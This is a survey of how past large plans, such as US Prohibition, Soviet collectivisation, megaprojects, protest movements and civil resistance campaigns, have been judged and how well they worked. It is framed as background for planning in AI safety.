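# Past attempts to shape the future and what they can teach AI safety

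## What counts as a plan to shape the future, and how to judge one

Governments, scientists, campaigners and foundations have often tried to shape the future, whether by eradicating diseases, controlling atomic energy, ending slavery, founding academic fields or holding back dangerous technologies. Not all of them succeeded, and in many cases historians still disagree about whether the effort made any difference. Historians, economists, political scientists and forecasting researchers have studied these attempts. The main difficulty in this research is that the world changes anyway, so people who get the future they planned for may have done little to bring it about.

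AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, through technical research on how they behave and rules for the companies and governments that build and use them. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes the writer Vernor Vinge warning of the "physical extinction of the human race" as early as 1993. People in the field often have to act before they can observe the systems they worry about, and sceptics such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have asked how anyone could know what to do. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to build the strongest version of that objection. Their exchange, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), used historical cases to examine how well people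 can plan decades ahead, because MIRI expected the AI events it cared about to be at least a few decades away. MIRI published the exchange after a handful of cases, without firm conclusions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, studied in 2016 and 2017 how young academic fields had grown. The research group AI Impacts then followed up 20 leads on early action against distant dangers. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for action taken decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working, and found no clear example.

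### What makes something a plan

In this report, a plan is a stated aim for the future with a proposed way of reaching it that someone tries to carry out. The proposed way, or mechanism, matters because it commits the planner to a chain of steps that other people can later check one at a time. A plan also has a time horizon, the period within which the aim should be achieved, although planners often leave it vague. The definition excludes hopes and forecasts that nobody acts on, and large effects that nobody aimed for. For example, the diplomats who ended the Thirty Years' War at Westphalia in 1648 wanted peace, and did not plan the system of sovereign states that later writers traced to their treaties.

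National Prohibition in the United States, which banned the making and selling of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933, has all the parts of such a plan. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (Blocker, 2006) describes what the prohibitionists had in mind. They wanted a country that did not drink, and expected better public health and cleaner politics to follow. Their mechanism was a constitutional amendment that would destroy the liquor industry, which they blamed for luring people into drink. They expected the change to take generations, as settled drinkers died off and children who grew up under the ban never started. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the movement from 1905, lobbied Congress and the state legislatures for the amendment, and federal and state officials then had to enforce it.

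### Four verdicts on Prohibition

People often confuse four questions about a plan to shape the future: whether anyone carried it out, whether its aim came about, whether the plan caused that, and whether the result was good. An answer to one does not settle the next. A government can carry out a plan fully and miss its aim, or see the aim come about for unrelated reasons. The claim that Prohibition failed does not distinguish among the four questions, and Blocker rejects it, calling the ban "partly successful as a public health innovation". Repeal, the usual evidence of failure, shows little more than how long the law lasted.

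The part of the plan that dealt with the legal industry went ahead almost completely. The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85 percent and legal retailers by 90 percent, and 27 of 318 wineries were left by 1925. Enforcement against illegal sellers was much weaker. The amendment gave the federal government and the states "concurrent power" to enforce it. The League assumed that state police and courts would do most of the work, so it did not insist on adequate federal money, and the states were then free to do very little. Levine and Reinarman's *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes massive and open violation, with alcohol easy to get in most of the country.

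There is also some doubt about which plan to judge. Congress drafted the Volstead Act, the enforcement law, only after the states had ratified the amendment, and the act classed any drink with at least 0.5 percent alcohol as intoxicating. Brewers had expected moderate-strength beer to stay legal, and many voters were probably just as surprised. But the act did not ban drinking itself, since it let people keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests.

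Official figures don't show whether Americans drank less during Prohibition, because they leave out the years when nearly all sales were illegal. *Apparent Per Capita Alcohol Consumption* (LaVallee and Yi, 2012) gives the US government's series, which divides recorded alcohol by the number of people aged 15 and over (14 and over from 1970). *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates consumption in the missing years from mortality, mental health and crime statistics.

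| Period | Gallons of pure alcohol per person per year |
|---|---|
| 1906–1910 | 2.60 |
| 1911–1915 | 2.56 |
| 1916–1919 | 1.96 |
| 1920–1933 | No official figure. Estimates start at about 30% of the pre-Prohibition level and rise within several years to 60–70% |
| 1934 | 0.97 |
| 1940 | 1.56 |
| 1950 | 2.04 |
| 1960 | 2.07 |
| 1973 | 2.62 |

Drinking fell a great deal and then partly recovered while the ban was still in force. The official figure for 1934 is probably too low, because the series misses illicit production and sales, and bootleggers are unlikely to have all stopped as soon as the ban ended. Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, which on a baseline of 2.6 gallons would mean roughly 1.6 to 1.8 gallons. Their estimates are also imperfect, since police can arrest fewer drunks without anyone drinking less. How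 long the recovery took depends on the baseline. Recorded drinking had returned to its 1916–1919 level by 1942, when it stood at 1.97 gallons, but it didn't return to its 1906–1910 level until 1973.

The prohibitionists said they wanted a generation of abstainers, but they did not get one. In 1939, 42 percent of Americans told pollsters that they did not drink. No comparable survey exists from before 1920, so nobody knows how much Prohibition changed that share.

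The claim that Prohibition caused the fall in drinking depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the plan. Here, that is how much Americans would have drunk in 1925 if the amendment had never passed. Attribution means judging how much of an outcome the plan caused, such as how much of the fall was due to the amendment and how much to the First World War. Recorded drinking had already dropped by about a quarter before the federal ban began. The magazine American Heritage attributes this drop to state prohibition laws and to wartime limits on using grain for beer and spirits. The same movement was behind the state laws, so their effect can be credited to its plan in the broad sense but not to the amendment, while the effect of the grain limits can be credited to neither.

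Mark Thornton, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that drinking was lowest in the depression of 1921 and rose from 1922 on. Thornton thinks it would probably have passed its old level even without repeal. But after repeal, recorded drinking stayed below the old peak for decades, including the prosperous 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

Economists who have tried to isolate Prohibition's effect on drinking disagree about its size and even its direction. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that the ban may even have increased drinking. One explanation Miron offers is that prices did not rise much, because black-market sellers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, cite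 lower-bound estimates of a fivefold rise in prices. Much of the dispute depends on how much prices rose, since a fivefold rise would very likely have reduced drinking.

*Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) found that the earlier state laws significantly reduced alcohol-related deaths. Its measure of prohibition accounts for late enforcement and for counties that were dry before their state was. Jacks and colleagues checked the county records behind that measure for a few states and found about three-quarters of the entries wrong, but Law and Marks also got their result from a separate analysis of urban deaths. The bans probably cut drinking, especially in the early years, but there is no trustworthy figure for how much.

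The end of Prohibition raises the same problem of attribution. Blocker argues that the Great Depression, an outside event that the planners did not control, ended Prohibition. Voters had put up with weak enforcement and bootlegging for years, and in 1928 they still elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over an open opponent of it. Four years later, with the economy in ruins, the promise of jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol won them over. Alcohol taxes had supplied roughly 15 percent of all government revenue before 1920. Jacks and colleagues give more weight to disillusion that built up through the 1920s. The 1928 election favours Blocker's account, though voters in a boom had other reasons to choose Hoover.

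The best evidence on whether the result was good comes from the uneven way repeal happened. States, counties and cities could stay dry, and by 1935 alcohol was legal in 835 cities and still banned in 128. Jacks and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who receives a treatment. They followed the same cities over time, which removes any lasting local taste for drink from the comparison, and they argue that the timing of each switch depended mostly on chance local events. When a city went wet, its death rate from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent, which amounts to 3,277 fewer deaths a year across the cities. They attribute the drop to the end of poisonous bootleg liquor, much of it made from industrial alcohol to which the government had ordered manufacturers to add methanol. But their earlier work on counties had found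 2.40 more infant deaths per 1,000 live births where alcohol became legal, and 2.82 more in dry counties with wet neighbours. Given both studies, they think repeal probably made public health worse.

Some of the harm may have lasted a lifetime. In *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues (2023) found that among people born in the 1930s, those born in wet states had 3.3 percent higher mortality between 1990 and 2004. The La Follette School's *Prohibition may have extended life for those born in dry counties* describes a study by Fletcher and Noghanibehambari, who found that people born in counties forced dry by state or federal law lived about 0.17 years longer in old age. The two researchers estimate a gain of 1.7 years for the people actually affected, but that larger figure depends on assumptions such as how many women drank during pregnancy.

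These figures alone can't settle whether Prohibition was worth having. It also fed organised crime and clogged the courts, and many Americans felt it was "an intolerable abridgement of personal freedom", in the words of a commission that *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes. People can agree on every death rate above and still disagree about the ban because they weigh health and liberty differently.

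### From one case to many

Anyone who uses Prohibition as evidence about another plan has to decide which kind of case it is. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one, such as all amendments to the US Constitution. A base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. The country has repealed one of its 27 amendments, so the base rate of repeal is about 4 percent. In 1920 it was zero, which is one reason the ban looked permanent. Another possible class is the other places that adopted large-scale prohibition in the same period. Blocker lists Iceland, Finland, Norway, Russia and Canada among them, and all of those bans later ended. Neither class is the correct one, and a forecaster in 1920 who looked only at amendments would have been badly wrong about whether Prohibition would last.

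How cases are chosen for a class can do as much damage. Choosing them because they succeeded or failed, called selection on the outcome, hides what separates successes from failures. A study of bans that looked only at famous collapses would have this problem. MIRI's project ran into it immediately. Sinick's 2013 post *Can we know what to do about AI?* listed possible cases of people acting on long-range predictions. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that many of them were known precisely because they had proved prescient or important, so the ratio of successes to failures in such a list was "almost meaningless". Sinick thought that was too strong and replied that the project was not simply counting. Shulman acknowledged that systematic differences between the successes and failures could still be interesting. Looking for those differences is a better use of a list of famous cases than calculating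 a success rate.

Researchers who study plans of this sort draw on seven kinds of evidence, which differ most in how well they deal with the counterfactual.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why a type of plan should work or fail, and what signs to look for | Gives no idea how often the reasons apply |
| Counts over many cases | Base rates | Results depend on who picked the cases and what they called success |
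| Natural experiments | How large an effect was, against a believable counterfactual | Rare, and tied to one place, period and outcome |
| Matched pairs (two similar plans with different outcomes) | Which difference may have mattered | Two cases always differ in several ways at once |
| Forecasting records | How far ahead planners saw correctly | A good forecast need not lead to useful action |
| Documentary histories | Who decided what, when and on what grounds | The counterfactual remains a matter of judgement |
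| Participants' own accounts | Motives and doubts that never reached the files | Faulty memory and self-interest |

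## Theories of why large plans succeed or fail

Most theorists of large-scale planning warn that planners know too little about the society they want to change and often can't correct their mistakes once the plan is under way. The main replies are that some problems need a large plan, and that planners may do better if they don't know in advance how hard their task will be.

### The case for small steps

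The philosopher Karl Popper, who left Austria shortly before the Nazis took it over, distinguished two ways of changing a society. A utopian engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds the existing one to match. A piecemeal engineer picks one evil, such as mass unemployment, changes an institution to reduce it, and compares the result with what they expected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he developed this idea in books meant to explain where totalitarianism came from.

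Part of his argument is that planners have to learn from their mistakes, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a social change. They can often trace a bad result back to a change in one institution, but if they change everything at once, they can't tell which change did the harm.

Popper argued that a blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", a passage quoted in a 1951 review, *The Politics of Democracy*. Rebuilding a society takes decades and hurts many people, so the rulers have to ignore most complaints, including those that would have shown them the plan was failing. In *Utopia and Violence*, he added that science can't settle which society is ideal, so planners who fail to persuade their rivals are likely to use force. He concluded that reformers should attack concrete evils one at a time, through institutions they can adjust later.

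Piecemeal reforms can be big. Popper's examples include national health and unemployment insurance, which a later government can amend. Prohibition is harder to classify. It dealt with a single industry, but the ban was in the Constitution, so Congress could not lift it or exempt a state that wanted to try something else.

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) gave similar advice, based on how officials make decisions. To set inflation policy thoroughly, for example, an official would have to rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings. They would then list every possible policy, including abolishing all markets and abolishing all controls, and work out which served those values best. Nobody has the time or knowledge for this, and citizens don't agree on the ranking. So officials take a simple goal, such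 as stable prices, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, pick one and return to the problem later.

An official who works like this will overlook some important consequences. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's reply that every important interest has a watchdog, so whoever gets hurt will protest and the next decision can take the harm into account. But some people have no watchdog, such as those not yet born or those living under a dictatorship. Critics also complained that small steps are too slow. Lindblom answered in 1979 that a quick series of small steps can change more than a rare large one, according to Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*.

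### Knowledge that planners can't collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked who should do economic planning. Everyone who decides how to use resources makes plans, so the dispute is about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy.

Hayek granted that a group of well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. They can't pass it to central planners as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide. They also need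 to know what is needed elsewhere in the economy, and they learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing what caused the shortage.

Hayek's argument is strongest against plans to run a whole economy. It is weaker against a vaccination campaign, which relies mostly on general scientific knowledge, although local staff will still know better than the ministry which families the vaccinators missed. Prices also don't reflect harms that nobody has to pay for, such as factory smoke. Where his premises hold, they favour plans that set an aim centrally and leave the method to people nearer the problem.

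### Scott's four conditions for disaster

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used a similar point about local knowledge to explain some of the worst state projects of the twentieth century. He argued that these projects shared four features and that "all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster". The first is administrative ordering, in which officials simplify a society so that they can count, tax and direct it. The second is what Scott called high modernism, an uncritical faith that experts can redesign social life along scientific lines. The third is an authoritarian state willing to force the design on people, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist.

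These conditions explain how such a scheme gets started. Scott argues that it then fails because any formal design leaves out practical know-how that people need to make it work. For example, workers who follow every rule exactly can bring a factory almost to a halt. Planners who ignore or suppress this know-how destroy something they depend on and can't replace.

Two of Scott's main cases are the Soviet Union's forced merger of peasant farms into collectives and Tanzania's forced settlement of its rural population in villages.

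| Condition | Soviet collectivisation, from 1929 | Tanzanian village settlement, 1973–1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering | Collective farms with sowing plans and delivery quotas replaced millions of household farms whose harvests officials could not measure | Officials moved scattered households into planned villages, often along roads |
| High modernism | Planners believed in huge mechanised farms, an idea they shared with American enthusiasts | Planners believed that orderly villages and modern methods would make farmers more productive |
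| Authoritarian state | The Communist Party seized grain and deported peasants it classed as rich | President Julius Nyerere made village life compulsory, and some officials burned houses to stop people going back |
| Weak civil society | War and revolution had worn the country down, and the party had banned its rivals | The only legal party had disbanded an independent association of farming villages |

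During collectivisation, Soviet peasants slaughtered much of their livestock rather than hand it over, and the famine of 1932–33 killed millions of people. Collectivisation did not bring the productive modern farming its planners had promised, but it gave the state much more control over the grain. Whether it failed therefore depends on which aim it is judged by.

Tanzania's government moved at least five million people, many of them to places far from good farmland. Food production fell and the country had to import grain, but drought struck in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the shortage the plan caused. The harm was much smaller than in the Soviet Union, which fits the theory, since Tanzania's government was milder and had less power to force its plan through.

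The Soviet case fits less neatly than the table suggests. Peasants resisted so widely in early 1930 that Stalin paused collectivization for some months, so rural society was not helpless. A society is also easy to call weak after its government has crushed it, so a fair test would require assessing all four conditions before anyone knew how the scheme turned out.

Scott chose these cases because they were disasters. Studying only disasters is a reasonable way to test whether the four conditions are necessary, since a single comparable disaster without one of them would refute the claim, but it can't show how often plans that meet all four end badly. Scott didn't oppose planning in general, and thought high modernism could encourage useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. An early draft of the book had a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American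 regional development agency, but Scott cut it for length.

### Does it help not to know the difficulties?

The development economist Albert Hirschman, in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), was more hopeful about planners' ignorance. He argued that people underestimate both how difficult a project will be and how good they are at solving problems. The first mistake leads them to start projects they would otherwise have refused, and once committed, they have to find solutions. The two mistakes roughly cancel out, so worthwhile projects get built. His best-known example was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85 percent of the bamboo it relied on died, and the managers found other sources of pulp.

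Everyone in the debate accepts that planners sometimes underestimate a project's difficulties but succeed because they also underestimated their ability to solve them. Hirschman made the stronger claim that this is typical. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested his claim on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. They reasoned that if he was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. On average, costs were 39 percent above forecast and benefits were 10 percent below. Only 327 of the projects had data on both, and 22 percent of those fitted Hirschman's pattern.

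Hirschman's evidence came from 11 projects financed by the World Bank. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* draws on a biography of Hirschman to show that he privately admitted emphasising unexpected successes, which is selection on the outcome. Some of the successes also didn't last. One of them, a paper mill, lost money throughout the 1970s.

The test has its own weakness, because it compares results with forecasts rather than measuring whether the project was worth building. Suppose planners expect a project to cost $100 million and bring $300 million in benefits, but it costs $150 million and brings $270 million. The project counts as evidence against Hirschman even though it leaves people $120 million better off. It may even be the kind of project he had in mind, if planners would have rejected it had they known the true cost. Data on finished projects can't show whether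 they would have.

Hirschman's defenders made other objections. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, argued that statistics were the wrong tool for testing the idea. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, wanted the test to include wider effects on a region's development. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that researchers have studied such effects in transport and found that the effects typically add only 10 to 20 percent to the benefits.

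In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) criticized the test for ignoring benefits over a project's whole life, and found Hirschman's pattern more common than its opposite among 161 World Bank projects. But these results came from supervisors rating projects from memory, and Flyvbjerg pointed out that four of the seven points on the rating scale counted as success.

*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) provides better evidence for Hirschman. It covers 43 dams whose economic value the World Bank had estimated both before and after construction. A third of the dams fitted Hirschman's pattern and 21 percent fitted the opposite one. The gains from the first group came to $11.3 billion and the losses from the second to $2.3 billion. In Flyvbjerg's data, by contrast, dams had the highest average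 cost overrun of any project type, at 96 percent, and produced less power than planned.

So the answer depends partly on which projects researchers include and how they measure benefits. But Hirschman's pattern is not typical in any of these samples. Even in Ika's survey, it described only about 12 percent of projects, according to figures Flyvbjerg reports.

### When small steps don't work

For some aims, a partial solution is useless or harmful. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967, because a gradual change would have caused crashes. If a campaign to eradicate a disease stops after removing 95 percent of cases, the disease can spread again, and every country has to keep paying for protection. A railway and the factories that would use it may each be unprofitable without the other, so their investors may wait for each other unless someone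 plans both together.

Large policy changes do happen. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* lists crises and mass public pressure among the circumstances in which they occur, although officials often revert to small steps when carrying them out.

The other problem with small steps is that people can't correct every mistake. Popper's and Lindblom's advice assumes that bad results show up soon enough to learn from, that someone can report them safely, and that decision-makers can still change course. *Assessing incrementalism* includes this last assumption, reversibility, among those behind Lindblom's method.

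If feedback is late, someone who moves in small steps may see nothing wrong and keep going. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, around 1930, but scientists did not warn until 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. If a mistake is irreversible, even one bad step may do lasting harm, so governments can't learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error.

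In such cases decision-makers have to rely more on theory, small-scale tests and near misses, and sometimes they have to act before the evidence is complete. This doesn't automatically favour a large plan, because its planners lack the same feedback and the plan may be just as hard to undo. The case for acting early and on a large scale is strongest when waiting would itself be irreversible. When waiting is safe, it makes more sense to delay irreversible steps and look for ways to get feedback sooner. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of Lindblom, likewise advises planners to keep their options open and schedule reviews.

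### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Reforms of single institutions reach their aims more often than attempts to remake a whole society, which tend to end in repression | Many societies remade from a blueprint without repression, by planners who corrected mistakes along the way |
| Hayek | Central control of details does worst where success depends on local, fast-changing facts | Central planners who do as well as local people at such tasks |
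| Lindblom | Most lasting policy change builds up from small adjustments | Most lasting change going back to a few large decisions |
| Scott | Every great disaster of state planning meets all four conditions | A comparable disaster in a democracy with a strong civil society |
| Hirschman | Projects that prove harder than expected typically bring unexpectedly high benefits too | Cost overruns that usually come with disappointing benefits, as in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data |
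| The case for large plans | Where an aim has a threshold, partial efforts achieve little until they pass it | Partial efforts that bring lasting gains in proportion to their size |

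## Success rates across many projects, campaigns and treaties

None of these theories estimates how often large plans succeed, but researchers have studied the outcomes of many large construction and technology projects, American protest groups, campaigns to overthrow governments, and international treaties. The success rates they report range from one in 200 for projects to about half for nonviolent campaigns, and much of that gap comes from differences in how researchers defined success.

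### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, whose data counted against Hirschman, has since collected records of more than 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the projects span more than 20 fields and 136 countries and date back to 1910. A project succeeds if it does at least as well as its planners forecast. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that 8.5 percent of projects met their forecasts for cost and time, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

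Flyvbjerg had earlier estimated an even lower rate in the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*. He reasoned that about one project in ten is on budget, one in ten is on time and one in ten delivers its benefits, so about one in a thousand does all three. This calculation assumes the three are unrelated. If they were, only 1 percent of projects would meet both budget and schedule, but 8.5 percent of those in the database did. Whatever keeps a project on budget apparently also helps keep it on time.

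The 0.5 percent figure is less certain than the 8.5 percent figure because planners seldom go back to measure benefits. The same lack of data limited Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test of Hirschman's idea. The definition of success is also strict. A project that goes 1 percent over budget counts as a failure, and so does the James Webb Space Telescope, which transformed astronomy but went 450 percent over budget.

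Averages for all projects hide large differences between types. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner give these figures in their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023):

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget | Average overrun among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% | 427% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
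| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

The average cost overrun alone can mislead. Most information technology projects finish somewhere near their budget, but a minority cost more than five times what their planners expected. Solar power projects do best, which Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders repeat the same small job and get better at it. Builders of a nuclear plant have far fewer chances to learn this way. Flyvbjerg and Gardner recommend looking for a building block like the solar panel in any large project, and call it the project's Lego in *‘What’s my Lego?’*.

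The main dispute about the data is over which budget to measure overruns from. The engineering researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that Flyvbjerg uses an early budget, set before engineers have settled the design, so some of the "overrun" is a change of plan. Flyvbjerg answers that decision-makers approve the project based on that early budget. His method is better for judging whether people knew what they were committing to, but it is less useful for judging how well the builders did their work.

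### Correcting an estimate with past results

Planners may underestimate costs because they are optimistic, or because they want their projects approved. McKinsey's *Megaprojects* describes managers who adjust the numbers until a project looks affordable. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What you Should Know about Megaprojects and Why*, called the result "survival of the unfittest", because the projects with the most flattering forecasts get funded and are also the most likely to disappoint.

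Reference class forecasting corrects for both causes without having to tell them apart. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects* (2021) lists it among the remedies for bad forecasts, along with rewards for forecasters who turn out to be right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the underlying idea in 1979, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for the British government in 2004. It goes like this:

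1. Choose a set of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. For each, divide the final cost by the cost its planners estimated when the project was approved.
3. Put these ratios in order, to see what share of projects stayed below each one.
4. Decide how large a risk of overspending is acceptable, and multiply the new estimate by the matching ratio.

Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance used 46 past rail projects. Half of them went more than 40 percent over their estimated costs, and one in five went more than 57 percent over. If a planner estimates that a railway line will cost $1 billion, a government content with an even chance of staying within budget should therefore set aside $1.40 billion, and one that wants an 80 percent chance should set aside $1.57 billion. The guidance gave different figures for roads, based on 172 projects, and for bridges and tunnels, based on 34.

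| Reference class | Even chance of staying within budget | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | $1.15 billion | $1.32 billion | $1.45 billion |
| Rail | $1.40 billion | $1.57 billion | $1.68 billion |
| Bridges and tunnels | $1.23 billion | $1.55 billion | $1.83 billion |

If much of the line runs underground, it could be classed as either a railway or a tunnel. Treating it as a railway gives a higher middle estimate, but anyone who wants to be 90 percent sure of staying within budget would need a larger one if it is classed as a tunnel. This is because tunnels usually overrun by less than railways, but occasionally by much more.

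The planner may also know something about this particular line. Kahneman and Tversky suggested moving from the typical result towards the planner's own prediction, but only as far as such predictions have earned:

corrected overrun = class average + r × (planner's prediction − class average)

r is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and the actual results, and the formula assumes that predictions vary about as much as results do. Suppose the planner has surveyed the ground and expects an overrun of 10 percent, the class average is 40 percent and r is 0.3. The corrected overrun is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40) = 31 percent, so the line should cost about $1.31 billion. If past predictions had been uncorrelated with results, r would be zero and the corrected overrun would be the class average of 40 percent, whatever the planner's survey found.

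The method doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Flyvbjerg's team helped to assess the risks of HS2, a British high-speed railway, and The Economist reported in 2023 that the railway's costs had doubled from the first estimate. Even allowing for some inflation, that overrun is probably worse than those of nine in ten of the 46 rail projects. A generous budget can also cause overspending if contractors learn how much money is available.

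### American protest groups

Protest groups have no standard of success as clear as a project's budget. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged those in power in the United States between 1800 and 1945, from abolitionists to cyclists who wanted better roads. This kept him from choosing groups because they had succeeded or failed, though the sample could include only groups that had left enough of a record for historians to find.

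Gamson judged each group by whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained what the group wanted for them. Twenty groups achieved both, 22 achieved neither, five won acceptance without gains, and six won gains without acceptance. The success rate is therefore 38 percent if success requires both, 49 percent if gains are enough, and 58 percent if either is enough.

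A group's success depended heavily on its goals. Of the 16 groups that tried to remove or replace their opponents, only one won gains for its people, compared with 25 of the other 37. Groups that used violence did better than average, but Gamson did not conclude that violence works. He thought groups were more likely to use it when they were confident and already making progress.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980. He found that once he separated out the groups that wanted to replace their opponents, a group's organisation and tactics made little difference to its success. Successes tended to come during national crises such as wars and depressions, which no group controlled. Smaller effects of tactics are hard to rule out with 53 cases, but Goldstone's result is a reason to be wary of copying the methods of groups that won.

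Both measures also miss slower changes. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* cites Gamson's later view that winning over the public is critical to changing policy. A group that shifted opinion and then collapsed would count as a complete failure in the 1975 study, even if others later won what it had asked for.

### Campaigns to overthrow governments

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied only campaigns with the kind of aim that nearly always failed in Gamson's sample. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covered 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. According to Commons Library's *The 3.5% Rule*, they counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The count therefore depends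 partly on judgements about whether a campaign contributed to the outcome.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the list to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is that unarmed campaigns attract more people, from more parts of society. Soldiers, officials and business owners are then more likely to have friends or relatives among the protesters, and to stop supporting the government.

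Critics doubt that the numbers prove this. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight statistical models behind the book's main claim, which estimate the advantage of nonviolence after adjusting for different combinations of factors, such as a country's population and how violently its government responded. In three of them, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Dworschak then added simulated failures of nonviolent campaigns to the data for the fullest model that still showed a statistically significant advantage, which covered 134 campaigns. Adding one failure was usually enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

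Such failures are probably missing, because a protest movement that fades leaves fewer traces than a lost war. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq named 13 South American campaigns that the original list left out. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth acknowledged some omissions but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for what to include.

Missing cases alone are unlikely to explain the whole gap in the later table. To bring the nonviolent rate down from 51 to 26 percent, researchers would need to have missed about 96 failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they recorded. A harder problem is that people may choose unarmed protest where the government is already likely to give way, in which case other methods would have worked just as well.

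Dworschak's test is harsh on nonviolence in one respect, because it compares campaigns of equal size although nonviolence is supposed to work by drawing bigger crowds. When Dworschak stopped holding size equal, nonviolence's advantage grew and it would have taken more missing failures to erase it, but some unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still account for it. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also found that modest changes to the models undid the result, and that the book had misreported some findings in ways that favoured its argument. They stress that nothing in the data suggests nonviolence backfires. So unarmed campaigns have succeeded more often, but nobody has shown that armed campaigns would have done better if they had given up their weapons.

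Campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reports that 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but less than 34 percent have since 2010, while the rate for violent ones fell to 8 percent. One suggested reason is that campaigns have become smaller. In the 1990s the average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3 percent after 2010. Another is that movements now rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes, which put more pressure on a government.

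Dahl et al. (2026) question the first of these reasons in *Only a Moment in Time*, which estimates how the effect of mass protest in autocracies changed between 1900 and 2019. They found that protest made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s until about 2011. Before then, protests could bring down rulers but usually did not lead to democracy. In Ethiopia in 1974, for example, soldiers took over from the emperor. Since the Arab Spring, large protests have not made governments measurably more likely to fall.

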